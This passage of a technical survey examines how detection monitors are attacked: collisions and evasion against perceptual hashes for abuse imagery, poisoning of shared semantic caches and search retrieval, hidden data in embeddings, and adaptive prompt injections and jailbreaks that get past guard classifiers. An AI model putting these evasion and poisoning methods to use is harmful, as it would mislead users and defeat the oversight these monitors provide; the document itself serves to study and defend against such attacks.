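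The attacks described so far try to get harmful inputs past a monitor, but an attacker can also make a harmless picture match one on a blocklist. Perceptual hashes offer little protection against this, since they are designed to give similar codes to different pictures. An attacker could send such pictures to an innocent person to get that person reported, or flood the reviewers with false alarms. A government could alter pictures popular with its critics to match the list, then see who shares them.

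Struppek and colleagues altered 10,000 ordinary photographs and got 90.8% of them to have exactly the same hash as an entry on a stand-in list of 20,580 dog pictures. Most of the altered photographs had patches of colour, though these were often hard to notice. The team targeted the listed hash already closest to each photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could match any chosen entry as easily.

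Prokos and colleagues chose their targets in advance. They took 30 random pairs of photographs and tried to alter the first in each pair so that it matched the second under PDQ and what appeared to be a leaked copy of PhotoDNA. Their best attack succeeded for 90% of the pairs with PhotoDNA and all of them with PDQ. They also evaded PhotoDNA with pictures that looked the same as the originals.

The PDQ result is less alarming than it sounds because hashes counted as matching if they differed by fewer than 90 bits. Jain's group estimated that at this threshold, more than a third of harmless images would match something on a large list. At stricter thresholds, the altered pictures became visibly noisy. A human reviewer would easily see that they were harmless, but by then the system might already have decrypted a private picture.

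An attacker needs to know a listed hash to cause a false match. Apple encrypted its list partly for this reason. But Struppek and colleagues point out that someone who possesses known abuse images could compute their hashes directly, some of which would probably be on the list.

### Keeping the hash and the list on a server

Operators have traditionally relied on secrecy. Microsoft supplies PhotoDNA only under confidentiality agreements, and child protection agencies require platforms to guard their lists. Prokos and colleagues found some evidence that hiding the hash function helps. They trained a stand-in network to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ, but attacks using it produced no false matches on the real hash. Stand-ins had worked much better against the detectors of altered images. However, they tried only one kind of stand-in and did not use it to test evasion.

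Matching on a server also makes experimenting risky, because someone who uploads altered copies of an illegal picture to see which get through may be reported the first time one matches. When the hashing runs on a device, the attacker can compute as many hashes as they like in private. If the device also stores the list unencrypted, they can check a picture against it without leaving a trace.

A hash function is hard to replace after a leak, so it fails Carlini and colleagues' test for a secret. An apparent copy of PhotoDNA has been public since 2021. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that an operator may be unable to move an existing database to a new hash. A platform that holds only the old hashes cannot compute new ones, so someone with the original images would have to hash them all again.

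The other drawback of matching on a server is that users' pictures have to be sent to it. Some designs send only the hash, but a hash still reveals something about its picture. A simple classifier given only a picture's NeuralHash code chose the correct category from 1,000 options 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Longer hashes would distinguish pictures better and might allow a wider match, but they would also reveal more.

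### Longer lists, more matches and classifiers

An operator who finds altered copies can add their hashes to the list. Jain and colleagues tested this by producing 50 altered versions of each of 100 photographs. The hashes of these versions typically differed from one another by about the match threshold, so listing one would often not catch the next. A longer list also causes more false flags. With PDQ at its narrowest threshold, increasing the number of listed pictures from 100,000 to 500,000 raised the false-positive rate from about 0.1% to 0.59%, although near-duplicates may again explain some of this. NCMEC had reported a database of 47.2 million.

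Apple's requirement of several matches per account protects better against accidental false flags than against evasion. In a simple model, Jain and colleagues compared users who shared 1,000 harmless pictures with offenders who shared 900 harmless pictures and 100 altered illegal ones. The two groups were about equally likely to reach any number of matches, because an altered illegal picture was roughly as likely to match as a harmless one. Requiring several matches would still work against offenders who don't alter their pictures.

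A platform could also run a classifier that judges what a picture shows, whether or not it resembles anything on the list. This might catch altered copies as well as new material, and an attacker would have to get past both monitors with the same picture. But classifiers are vulnerable to small alterations too, as work on adversarial examples showed. If either monitor can raise a flag, the combination also produces more false positives than hashing alone. A false positive from a classifier may be a more serious intrusion than an accidental hash match, since the pictures a classifier is most likely to flag include innocent family photographs.

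### Human review

Reviewers are the main protection against false matches. According to Prokos and colleagues, US companies must look at suspected abuse material before reporting it to NCMEC, and a reviewer can quickly dismiss a falsely matched picture of a kayak. Review doesn't catch evasion, because nobody looks at the pictures that the monitor lets through.

Twenning and colleagues note that review is expensive and hard to scale. At ten seconds per picture, reviewing the 5 million daily false flags in the lowest PDQ estimate would take about 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts, and reviewing 135 million would take about 47,000. Operators therefore choose narrow thresholds, which make evasion easier. With encrypted messages, reviewers would also see private pictures that the encryption was supposed to protect.

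### Do offenders adapt?

A defender of hash matching could accept all these results and reply that most offenders never try to evade it. NCMEC received over 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020, and large technology companies sent it nearly 30 million in 2021. Not all of these came from hash matching, but they suggest that many people share illegal material without disguising it. When the EU's legal basis for voluntary scanning was about to lapse in March 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, as reported in Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

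This strongly supports continuing to scan on servers, where the system already exists and catches careless offenders, but it is weaker evidence that evasion is rare, because nobody counts the images that go undetected. Twenning and colleagues say that offenders are increasingly moving to encrypted channels, which is a way of adapting to scanning.

The average offender's skill may also matter less than it seems. Prokos and colleagues point out that once someone has made a copy that escapes matching, other people can share it without being flagged, until a different list or monitor catches it. One capable person could therefore supply many who know nothing about hashing. Extending scanning to encrypted messages would give capable offenders more reason to make such copies, so experience with scanning on today's servers may not be a good guide to how well scanning encrypted messages would work.

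### Newer hashes

Designers have started to build hashes whose resistance to small image changes can be verified mathematically. CertPHash (2025) trains a hash network for this resistance and then verifies how large a change it can withstand. An operator would have to replace its existing hash to use CertPHash.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, propose a system called DualShield that works with existing learned hashes. It adds random noise to the uploaded picture and the listed one, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the noisy comparisons give a match, where p is above one half. Then no change to the upload smaller than

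R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can undo the match, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.32. The noise is fresh each time, so it is the kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues accept.

The second part of DualShield invisibly changes a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are easier to match. Across eight hashes, the two parts together reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. Sun and colleagues adapted these attacks to the defence, which makes the result more credible than most of those in the previous section, although other researchers have not yet had much time to attack DualShield.

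The guarantee covers only very small changes. The certified distance was about 0.3. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture with brightness from 0 to 1, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about a fifth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee does not cover the much larger drop in attack success, which was only measured.

DualShield also suits copyright enforcement better than the detection of abuse images. A photographer can treat a picture before publishing it, but a platform can't do that with an abuse image, so only the noisy comparisons would be available. Those require many hashes of each listed picture with noise added, which only someone holding the original can compute. Platforms use hash lists partly to avoid storing the originals.

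### Scanning rules in the EU and the UK

EU law affects robustness mainly through where it allows scanning. Companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft voluntarily scan unencrypted messages under an exception to the EU's privacy rules. The exception expired on 3 April 2026 after talks on extending it failed, Digital Watch reported. In July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, and the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. Matching under this exception can therefore stay on servers for now.

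The permanent rules are still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children, while the European Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users. Companies can use a hash list to find known images, but they need classifiers to detect new images and grooming, and classifiers produce more false positives.

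The exclusion of encrypted content may not last. Reuter reported on 2 December 2026, in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, that the Irish presidency of the EU Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the plans, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that negotiators hope to finish on 8 December and that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. If companies moved the matching onto devices, attackers would have the access that Jain's and Struppek's groups assumed.

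The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom require services to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy. If testers measured accuracy only on ordinary copies, all five hashes that Jain's group evaded might do well.

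## Systems that trust whatever lies close in embedding space

Hash matching flags a picture as suspicious if it resembles something on a list, but many systems built around language models accept an item because its embedding is close to one already stored. For example, a search tool returns the stored passages closest to a question. A semantic cache gives a user the stored answer to somebody else's question if the two questions are close enough.

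### Cosine similarity

Most of these systems measure closeness by the angle between two embeddings. The cosine similarity of u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where the dot product u · v multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

Suppose a cache holds an answer to "Can children take aspirin?", and the question's embedding is (2, 1, 2). The table compares this question with three new ones, using invented embeddings that all have length 3.

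| New question | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is aspirin safe for kids? | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 0.89 |
| Can adults take aspirin? | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the cache would reuse the answer for the first two questions, but that answer would be wrong for the second. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and usually separate questions better than this. But two questions that need different answers can still be close because they share a topic.

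### How a semantic cache works

Running a language model is slow and expensive, and many people ask similar questions. GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, embeds each new question and retrieves the stored questions with the most similar embeddings. A slower, more accurate model then scores these candidates. If the best score reaches the threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer. Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Alibaba offer simpler versions that use a single embedding model.

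Users normally share one cache, since one person seldom asks the same thing twice. A small trusted region should be hard to enter if the defender chose what to trust, but here anyone who can ask a question can add an entry. An attacker can therefore place a harmful answer close to a question that other people are likely to ask, and those people can receive it without doing anything unusual.

### Two studies of cache poisoning

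*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an innocent question retrieved the planted entry. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the returned answer had the meaning the attacker wanted. The measures aren't identical, but the results are close.

| System | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
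|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, text answers | 83–87% | 88% |
| GPTCache, generated images | – | 81% |
| AWS | 78–81% | 82% |
| Azure | 87–88% | 89% |
| Alibaba | – | 87% |

Without an attack, none of the innocent questions in Zhang's tests retrieved a planted entry. The groups ran the cloud tests with black-box access. Wu's group used only its own deployments, so no outside users received the planted answers. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure said they were still investigating.

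The attack can still work when victims word a question differently than the attacker expected. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 variations on each of 20 target questions for GPTCache, and on average 95.7% of the variations received the planted answer. The figure fell to 70.0% when the attacker had tuned the entry to the cache's own embedding model, probably because the tuning fitted the entry too closely to a single wording.

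The damage can be worse when a cache stores actions as well as text. Zhang's group tested an AI agent that reused stored tool calls, and the attack cut the accuracy of its answers from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a separate demonstration, a simulated investment agent placed a sell order for a user who had only asked about market news.

Zhang's headline figure for GPTCache comes from favourable conditions. The attacker prepared the entries on a stand-in embedding model. The study later tried all twelve pairings of four models as stand-in and target, and the pairing used for the headline figure transferred best, at 86.9%. Eight of the other eleven reached only about 50% to 60%. Hiding the choice of embedding model might therefore help, but both groups still succeeded about 80% of the time or more against the cloud providers, which don't disclose their embedding models.

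Real traffic may also hinder the attack. Wu's group found that the attack worked less well when the cache already held very similar questions from other users. A busy cache replaces its entries quickly, and Alibaba's default setting deletes them after ten seconds. An attacker would therefore have to keep planting the same answer. An operator might notice this, although the attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

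### Can a similarity key resist collisions?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in semantic caching. A good cryptographic hash has an avalanche effect: changing one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of about one half. This makes it hard to find a collision, which is a pair of inputs with the same hash. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, locality, because it saves money only if similar questions lead to the same entry. Increasing a key's locality weakens its avalanche effect. Perceptual hashes face the same conflict.

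They also prove a lower bound on mistakes. Let h be the share of questions for which the cache returns a stored answer, and c the share for which that answer would be correct. Then

P(wrong answer | stored answer returned) ≥ 1 − c/h.

If the stored answer would be correct for 30% of questions but the cache returns it for 40%, at least a quarter of the returned answers are wrong. An operator who sets the threshold too low to increase savings is therefore certain to serve wrong answers. The bound is uninformative when the share of questions for which the cache returns a stored answer is no larger than the share for which that answer would be correct. It also covers only ordinary errors, not deliberate collisions.

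The argument rules out using a cryptographic hash as the key, but it doesn't prove that every similarity key is easy to attack. A cache only needs collisions to be hard to find when the questions have different answers, and a key could in principle achieve this while still keeping paraphrases together. The success rates show that embedding models don't offer this protection. I read the theory as an explanation of why the problem is hard, and the experiments as the evidence that current caches are vulnerable.

 

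In Wu's tests, raising the cache's similarity threshold hardly changed the attack's success until the threshold passed 0.95, when success dropped sharply. But a cache that strict would miss many genuine paraphrases.

### Defences for caches

Zhang's group tried adding a secret piece of text to every question before computing its embedding. This resembles Anagram's secret pattern but helped much less, lowering the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. That is probably because the altered questions still have to stay close to each other for the cache to work, so an attack prepared without the secret often still succeeds. Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks on other users but loses most of the savings, which come from sharing.

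Other defences look for strange text using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a passage. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wₜ | the words before wₜ)).

Wu's group tested a perplexity filter, a defence that rewords each question, and a vote among three classifiers trained to detect prompt injection. The three defences had average F1 scores of 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50 against black-box attacks. The classifiers caught nearly all the attacks that used obvious injection phrases. Attacks that supplied misleading background material looked like ordinary requests, and the classifiers caught none of them.

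The group's own defence checks whether the stored answer fits the new question. If someone asks for the world's highest mountain and the stored answer describes Mount Fuji, a language model will assign that answer a low probability. The defence raised F1 to 0.87, with recall between 81% and 100%. It is weaker on open-ended questions, because recommending an obscure headset is a natural reply to someone asking which one to buy.

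Nearly all the matches in a real cache would be harmless, so the defence's precision would probably be lower in practice. That matters less here than for most monitors, because a false alarm only means the language model has to answer the question from scratch.

In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later put this defence through a harder test. They ran four attacks optimised to produce fluent text and measured how often the system still returned the planted answer.

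| Defence | Planted answers returned | Harmless paraphrases still matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–97% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the question | 65–97% | 95% |
| Wu's check of question and answer | 41–72% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1–87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0–14% | 93% |

LaCache, their own design, starts to answer the new question before reusing a stored answer. A small model writes the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and the cache returns the stored answer only if that answer begins in a similar way. The attacker chooses the planted question but can't control how the model answers the victim's, and the planted answer has to differ from the model's answer to do any harm. LaCache relies on something the attacker can't easily shape, like the intrusion detectors that watch the opening stage of a break-in. It kept 73% to 97% of the savings that an ordinary cache would provide.

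Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache detects attacks with high probability, provided that the harmful answer clearly differs from the honest one and that the difference appears early. When they adapted two attacks to the defence, one succeeded in none of 200 attempts and the other in four of 200. But answers that began correctly and turned harmful later succeeded 17% of the time. Most of these gave the correct answer first and then often contradicted it, which might make a reader suspicious. Checking more of the answer should catch more of them but would reduce the savings. The guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation that stays close to the honest answer.

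### Planted passages in search results

Search tools have a similar weakness if outsiders can add to the collection they search. Many AI systems retrieve passages to give a language model as background, some of them from public sources such as Wikipedia or Reddit. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine embedding models on a collection of 8.8 million passages, against an attacker who had white-box access to the model but couldn't read the collection.

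With six of the nine models, ten planted passages reached the top ten results for an average of more than half the unseen questions on a chosen topic. In a simulated product search, ten planted passages got an invented phone brand into the top ten for 76% of questions, about the same as the iPhone, while ten ordinary advertisements for the brand never got there. Covering every topic at once was much harder. With most models, 100 passages reached the top ten for only about 5% to 20% of general questions.

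They then tested two filters, both set to remove no genuine passages. A fluency filter, which removes passages with unusually high perplexity, stopped the original attack, but versions adapted to produce more natural text kept most of their success.

Filtering by vector length worked better, though it applies only to models that rank passages by dot product. The dot product equals ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v), so a long embedding can score highly without pointing in the right direction. In the aspirin example, making the embedding of the question about Peru ten times longer raises its dot product from 1 to 10, above the genuine paraphrase's 8, while its cosine similarity stays at 0.11. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that planted passages tended to have unusually long embeddings. An attacker who knew about the filter could shorten the embeddings, but the passages then reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions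 on the model they tested. Without a filter, a single planted passage reached the top ten for every question on that model. The filter weakens the attack this much because the attack depended on long embeddings, whereas it didn't need clumsy wording.

Using cosine similarity removes the advantage of length, but attacks can still succeed. Some models place nearly all text in a narrow range of directions, and these models seemed easier to attack. With the model E5, unrelated statements had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the target questions, compared with 0.02 for another model, MiniLM. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore much easier to reach with E5. Zhang's GPTCache tests used a small version of E5 with that threshold, which may have made the attack easier. This can't fully explain the attack's success, because Liang's group set the threshold separately for each model and still saw hit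 rates of about 80% or more without defenses.

### Detectors for altered embeddings

The attacks so far use text that an embedding model processes normally. Someone with access to the database could instead alter the stored embeddings. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) considers an insider who hides confidential data in small changes to embeddings, so that an accomplice with a copy of the database can recover it. Wanger surveyed seven vector databases and libraries, and none checks for such changes by default.

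A monitor can be a one-class detector, which learns only from clean examples. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) typically works much like the density detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated on images. It adds up how close an embedding is to each clean example, using weights learned in training, and flags the embedding if the total is too low. Wanger also tested an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that are alone after only a few splits.

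The table gives each detector's AUC for telling altered embeddings from clean ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The embeddings have length 1, and the first column gives the largest change allowed.

| Largest change | SVM, plain noise | SVM, informed attacker | Isolation forest, plain noise | Isolation forest, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.580 | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.404 |
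| 0.10 | 0.691 | 0.000 | 0.484 | 0.327 |
| 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.103 |

The SVM made no mistakes against the largest amount of plain noise. But its AUC was 0.000 at every size of change against an attacker with white-box access. It rated the altered embeddings as more normal than the clean ones because the attacker had moved them towards the most typical part of the clean data. A defender could start flagging embeddings that look too typical, but an informed attacker could then aim for an average score.

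This was a small test, with 200 embeddings in each group, each 128 numbers long. Wanger also didn't check whether the disguised embeddings could still carry hidden data, so the result shows that the detector is easy to fool, but not that an attacker could steal data while fooling it.

Other tests in the paper did use working hidden messages. Neither detector did better than guessing on any of the five embedding models when the messages were hidden with small changes that preserve the distances between embeddings. Larger messages were easier to detect. With 6,705 real embeddings for training, the SVM reached an AUC of at least 0.83 for 64-byte messages and 1.000 for the longest ones.

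### Signed records of origin

Wanger's alternative, VectorPin, checks whether an embedding has changed, rather than whether it looks normal. When a model produces an embedding, VectorPin records cryptographic hashes of the source text and the embedding, along with the model's name, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check whether the stored embedding is the one VectorPin signed. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so the check detects every alteration in the study, including those the detectors missed.

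VectorPin benefits from the avalanche effect because a stored embedding should never change. The same effect makes a cryptographic hash useless as a cache key, since a cache has to recognise questions that differ in wording. VectorPin also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since everything except the signing key can be public and an operator can replace the key if it leaks. However, harmless changes also fail the check. For example, some databases compress embeddings and return only an approximation, which would no longer match the original's record.

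A valid record certifies only that the key holder signed this embedding for this text and model. It can't show that the text was true, or that nobody had tampered with it before the model processed it. Someone who steals the key or controls the signing step can obtain valid records for altered embeddings. Wanger acknowledges these limits, which matter for the insider in the study because that person can already write to the system that adds documents. VectorPin would stop the insider only if they had no access to the signing step.

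Signing embeddings would not stop the attacks on caches and search tools either. A planted passage and a question written to poison a cache both have embeddings that match their text, so they would receive valid signatures and pass every check.

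## Text classifiers that screen language-model prompts and answers

VectorPin can confirm that an embedding matches its text, but it doesn't check whether the text is harmful. For that, AI companies often use a guard classifier, a monitor that examines the text itself. An input guard checks the user's prompt, or a web page or email that the model is about to process, and an output guard checks the model's answer. When the guard flags a text, the system blocks it and usually gives the user a standard refusal. Guards are popular partly because a developer can add one to any model without retraining the model.

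### How developers train a guard

A developer collects texts labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and fine-tunes a language model, often a small one, to give each text x a score f(x). The function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns this score into a probability p, and training reduces the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is large when the guard is confident and wrong.

The guard learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be harm. If most of the harmful examples come from forums and most of the harmless ones from news sites, a guard can do well by recognising forums. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, avoid this by training on pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contains a prompt injection, usually one that a browser agent had come across on a real website, and the other is the same page without it. They add a penalty to the usual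 training objective:

log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))),

where x⁺ is the page with the injection, x⁻ is the clean copy, and m is the gap they want between the two scores. With m = 0.5, a gap of 0.2 costs 0.85 and a gap of 3 costs only 0.08. The two pages share a topic, layout and style, so the guard can widen the gap only by responding to the injection.

This guard reads a page in overlapping windows and uses the highest window score as the page's score. Harmless text elsewhere on the page therefore can't lower the score the way good words did in spam filters, although wording inside the same window still can. On pages in their original HTML, the guard reached an F1 score of 98.3% and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-5.5, a much larger model given only a written policy, flagged 21% of them.

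Guards also differ in what they flag as harmful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 36.7% of harmful requests and 48.5% of jailbreaks. When the same study used a language model as a judge and varied the wording of its instructions, recall on prompt injections ranged from 11% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Much of the apparent gain from better instructions may therefore have come from a stricter threshold.

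### The twelve-defence study

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in October 2025, including four stand-alone detectors. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model built for reading text rather than writing it. The fourth detector, Google's Model Armor, has a proprietary design. The other eight defences change the prompt, retrain the model or rely on a hidden test.

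The study tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. The automated attacker saw each detector's score and verdict and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
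|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance may come from flagging more text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would last if PIGuard were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Flagging more text can't be the whole explanation, though, because Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks.

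The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. Adding PromptGuard did not change that rate, while PIGuard reduced it to 49%.

The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used to test both people and the automated attack, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it counts hundreds of people as a single attacker. The best participant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them.

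Most individual submissions failed, but success rates were often higher when a detector was present. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how much practice they had. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how much protection a detector adds.

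### Harmful text that reads like ordinary text

Many of the successful inputs looked like routine workplace notes, with no obviously harmful content and no clear attempt to override the user. Whether such a note is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a detector given only the text has neither piece of information. If a colleague and an attacker write the same sentence, it gets the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. Genuine notes are far more common than planted ones, so flagging both would mostly produce false alarms.

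In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Protect AI's detector flagged 13.6% of real harmless items and only 9.8% of attacks, so an item it flagged was slightly less likely to be an attack than one it let through. This is worse than the worked example at the start, where attacks scored higher than harmless inputs on average.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that injections mild enough to escape a detector are also too mild to work. For two production detectors, the attacks they confidently missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught. Between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks had got past the detectors.

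Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of a defence because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### Defences that rely on a hidden test

Two of the twelve defences check how a model behaves when it reads a suspicious text. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text, which has presumably distracted the model. An attacker can't guess the key and the operator can replace it at any time, so the key looks like the kind of secret that Carlini and colleagues would accept. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

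Data Sentinel flags a text if it stops a model from following a test instruction, but a text can change how the main model understands its task without disturbing that test. Nasr and colleagues evaded Data Sentinel in every case without needing to know the key used in the test, and the main model then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

MELON runs an agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the material it read must have caused the action, because the second run doesn't include the user's request. An automated attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, since some injections happened to take effect only in the first run. An attacker who knew the full method succeeded 95%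 of the time.

A secret protects a monitor only if the attacker has to know it to evade the monitor. This was true of Anagram, where a packet must look normal under a division of its bytes that the attacker can't see. But with Data Sentinel and MELON, the attacker could do harm without disturbing the hidden test.

### Newer guards for prompts and web pages

Later tests found similar gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested four guards on 50 harmful prompts. When a general-purpose automated attack altered the prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard still caught nearly all of them. When a white-box attack also targeted the guard, WildGuard caught 22%, Llama Guard 3 caught 2%, and Llama Guard 4 and PromptGuard 2 caught none.

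The paper's own defence was also vulnerable. Training it on examples of successful evasion raised its accuracy to 96%, but a new attack on the retrained version reduced this to 48%. Accuracy fell to 24% for the version trained without those examples, so retraining helped but did not solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues put their web-page guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. The researchers then let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour.

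| Measure | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The guard slowed the attacker down, which is useful if an operator notices repeated attempts. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, which accounts for most of the loss in ordinary tasks. A more resistant model would have helped more than the guard did. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with no guard, the same kind of attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks within 64 attempts, and on only 8% of the tasks where the aim was to change something, such as a file.

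A model can detect an injection and still follow it. Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to classify the page. A separate guard can therefore help even if it detects injections no better than the model it protects, because it blocks the pages it flags.

*WARD* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It trained a guard for web agents against attackers that adapted to the guard, and reported strong robustness. This resembles the adversarial training that has held up best for images. One of the tests favours WARD because it used A3T, the same attack system that the paper credits with making the guard robust. The paper also reported good results against PIArena, a separate attack framework. Outside groups have had little time to attack the guard.

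### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that guards can resist skilled attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain such as chemical weapons, rather than to block every harmful answer. They reasoned that a novice following a complex process would need reliable, detailed answers at every step. If an attacker gets a full answer to each step with probability 0.6, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting full answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, since an attacker can ask again and a method that works on one step may work on the next. Sharma and colleagues offer their version of this calculation only as an illustration.

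Their guards start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category, and the developers vary these by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known types of jailbreak. They train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new training data. Without the list of permitted content, the guards refuse too many harmless requests.

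The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, training gradually shifts from the current estimate to the highest so far,

p(t) = max over τ ≤ t of σ(z(τ)),

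where z(τ) is the classifier's raw score after token τ and σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, described its architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six, even with all of that person's reports combined.

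The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have deployed it. An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. The human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results are not direct evidence about the improved version. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026), a bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. It presumably came from later testing, since none of the 113 reports qualified as one.

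Some of the testers' best results came from weaknesses in the grading. Long answers could earn points for detail without being very useful, and some testers reworded a question until it was no longer clearly harmful. Sharma and colleagues argue that many high-scoring answers were therefore less helpful than their scores suggest. Another apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

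### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Further testing showed that separate classifiers for prompts and answers let through harmful text that looked harmless in isolation. A harmful request could get past the input classifier if its parts were scattered through a long and otherwise harmless prompt. The output classifier could miss an answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt.

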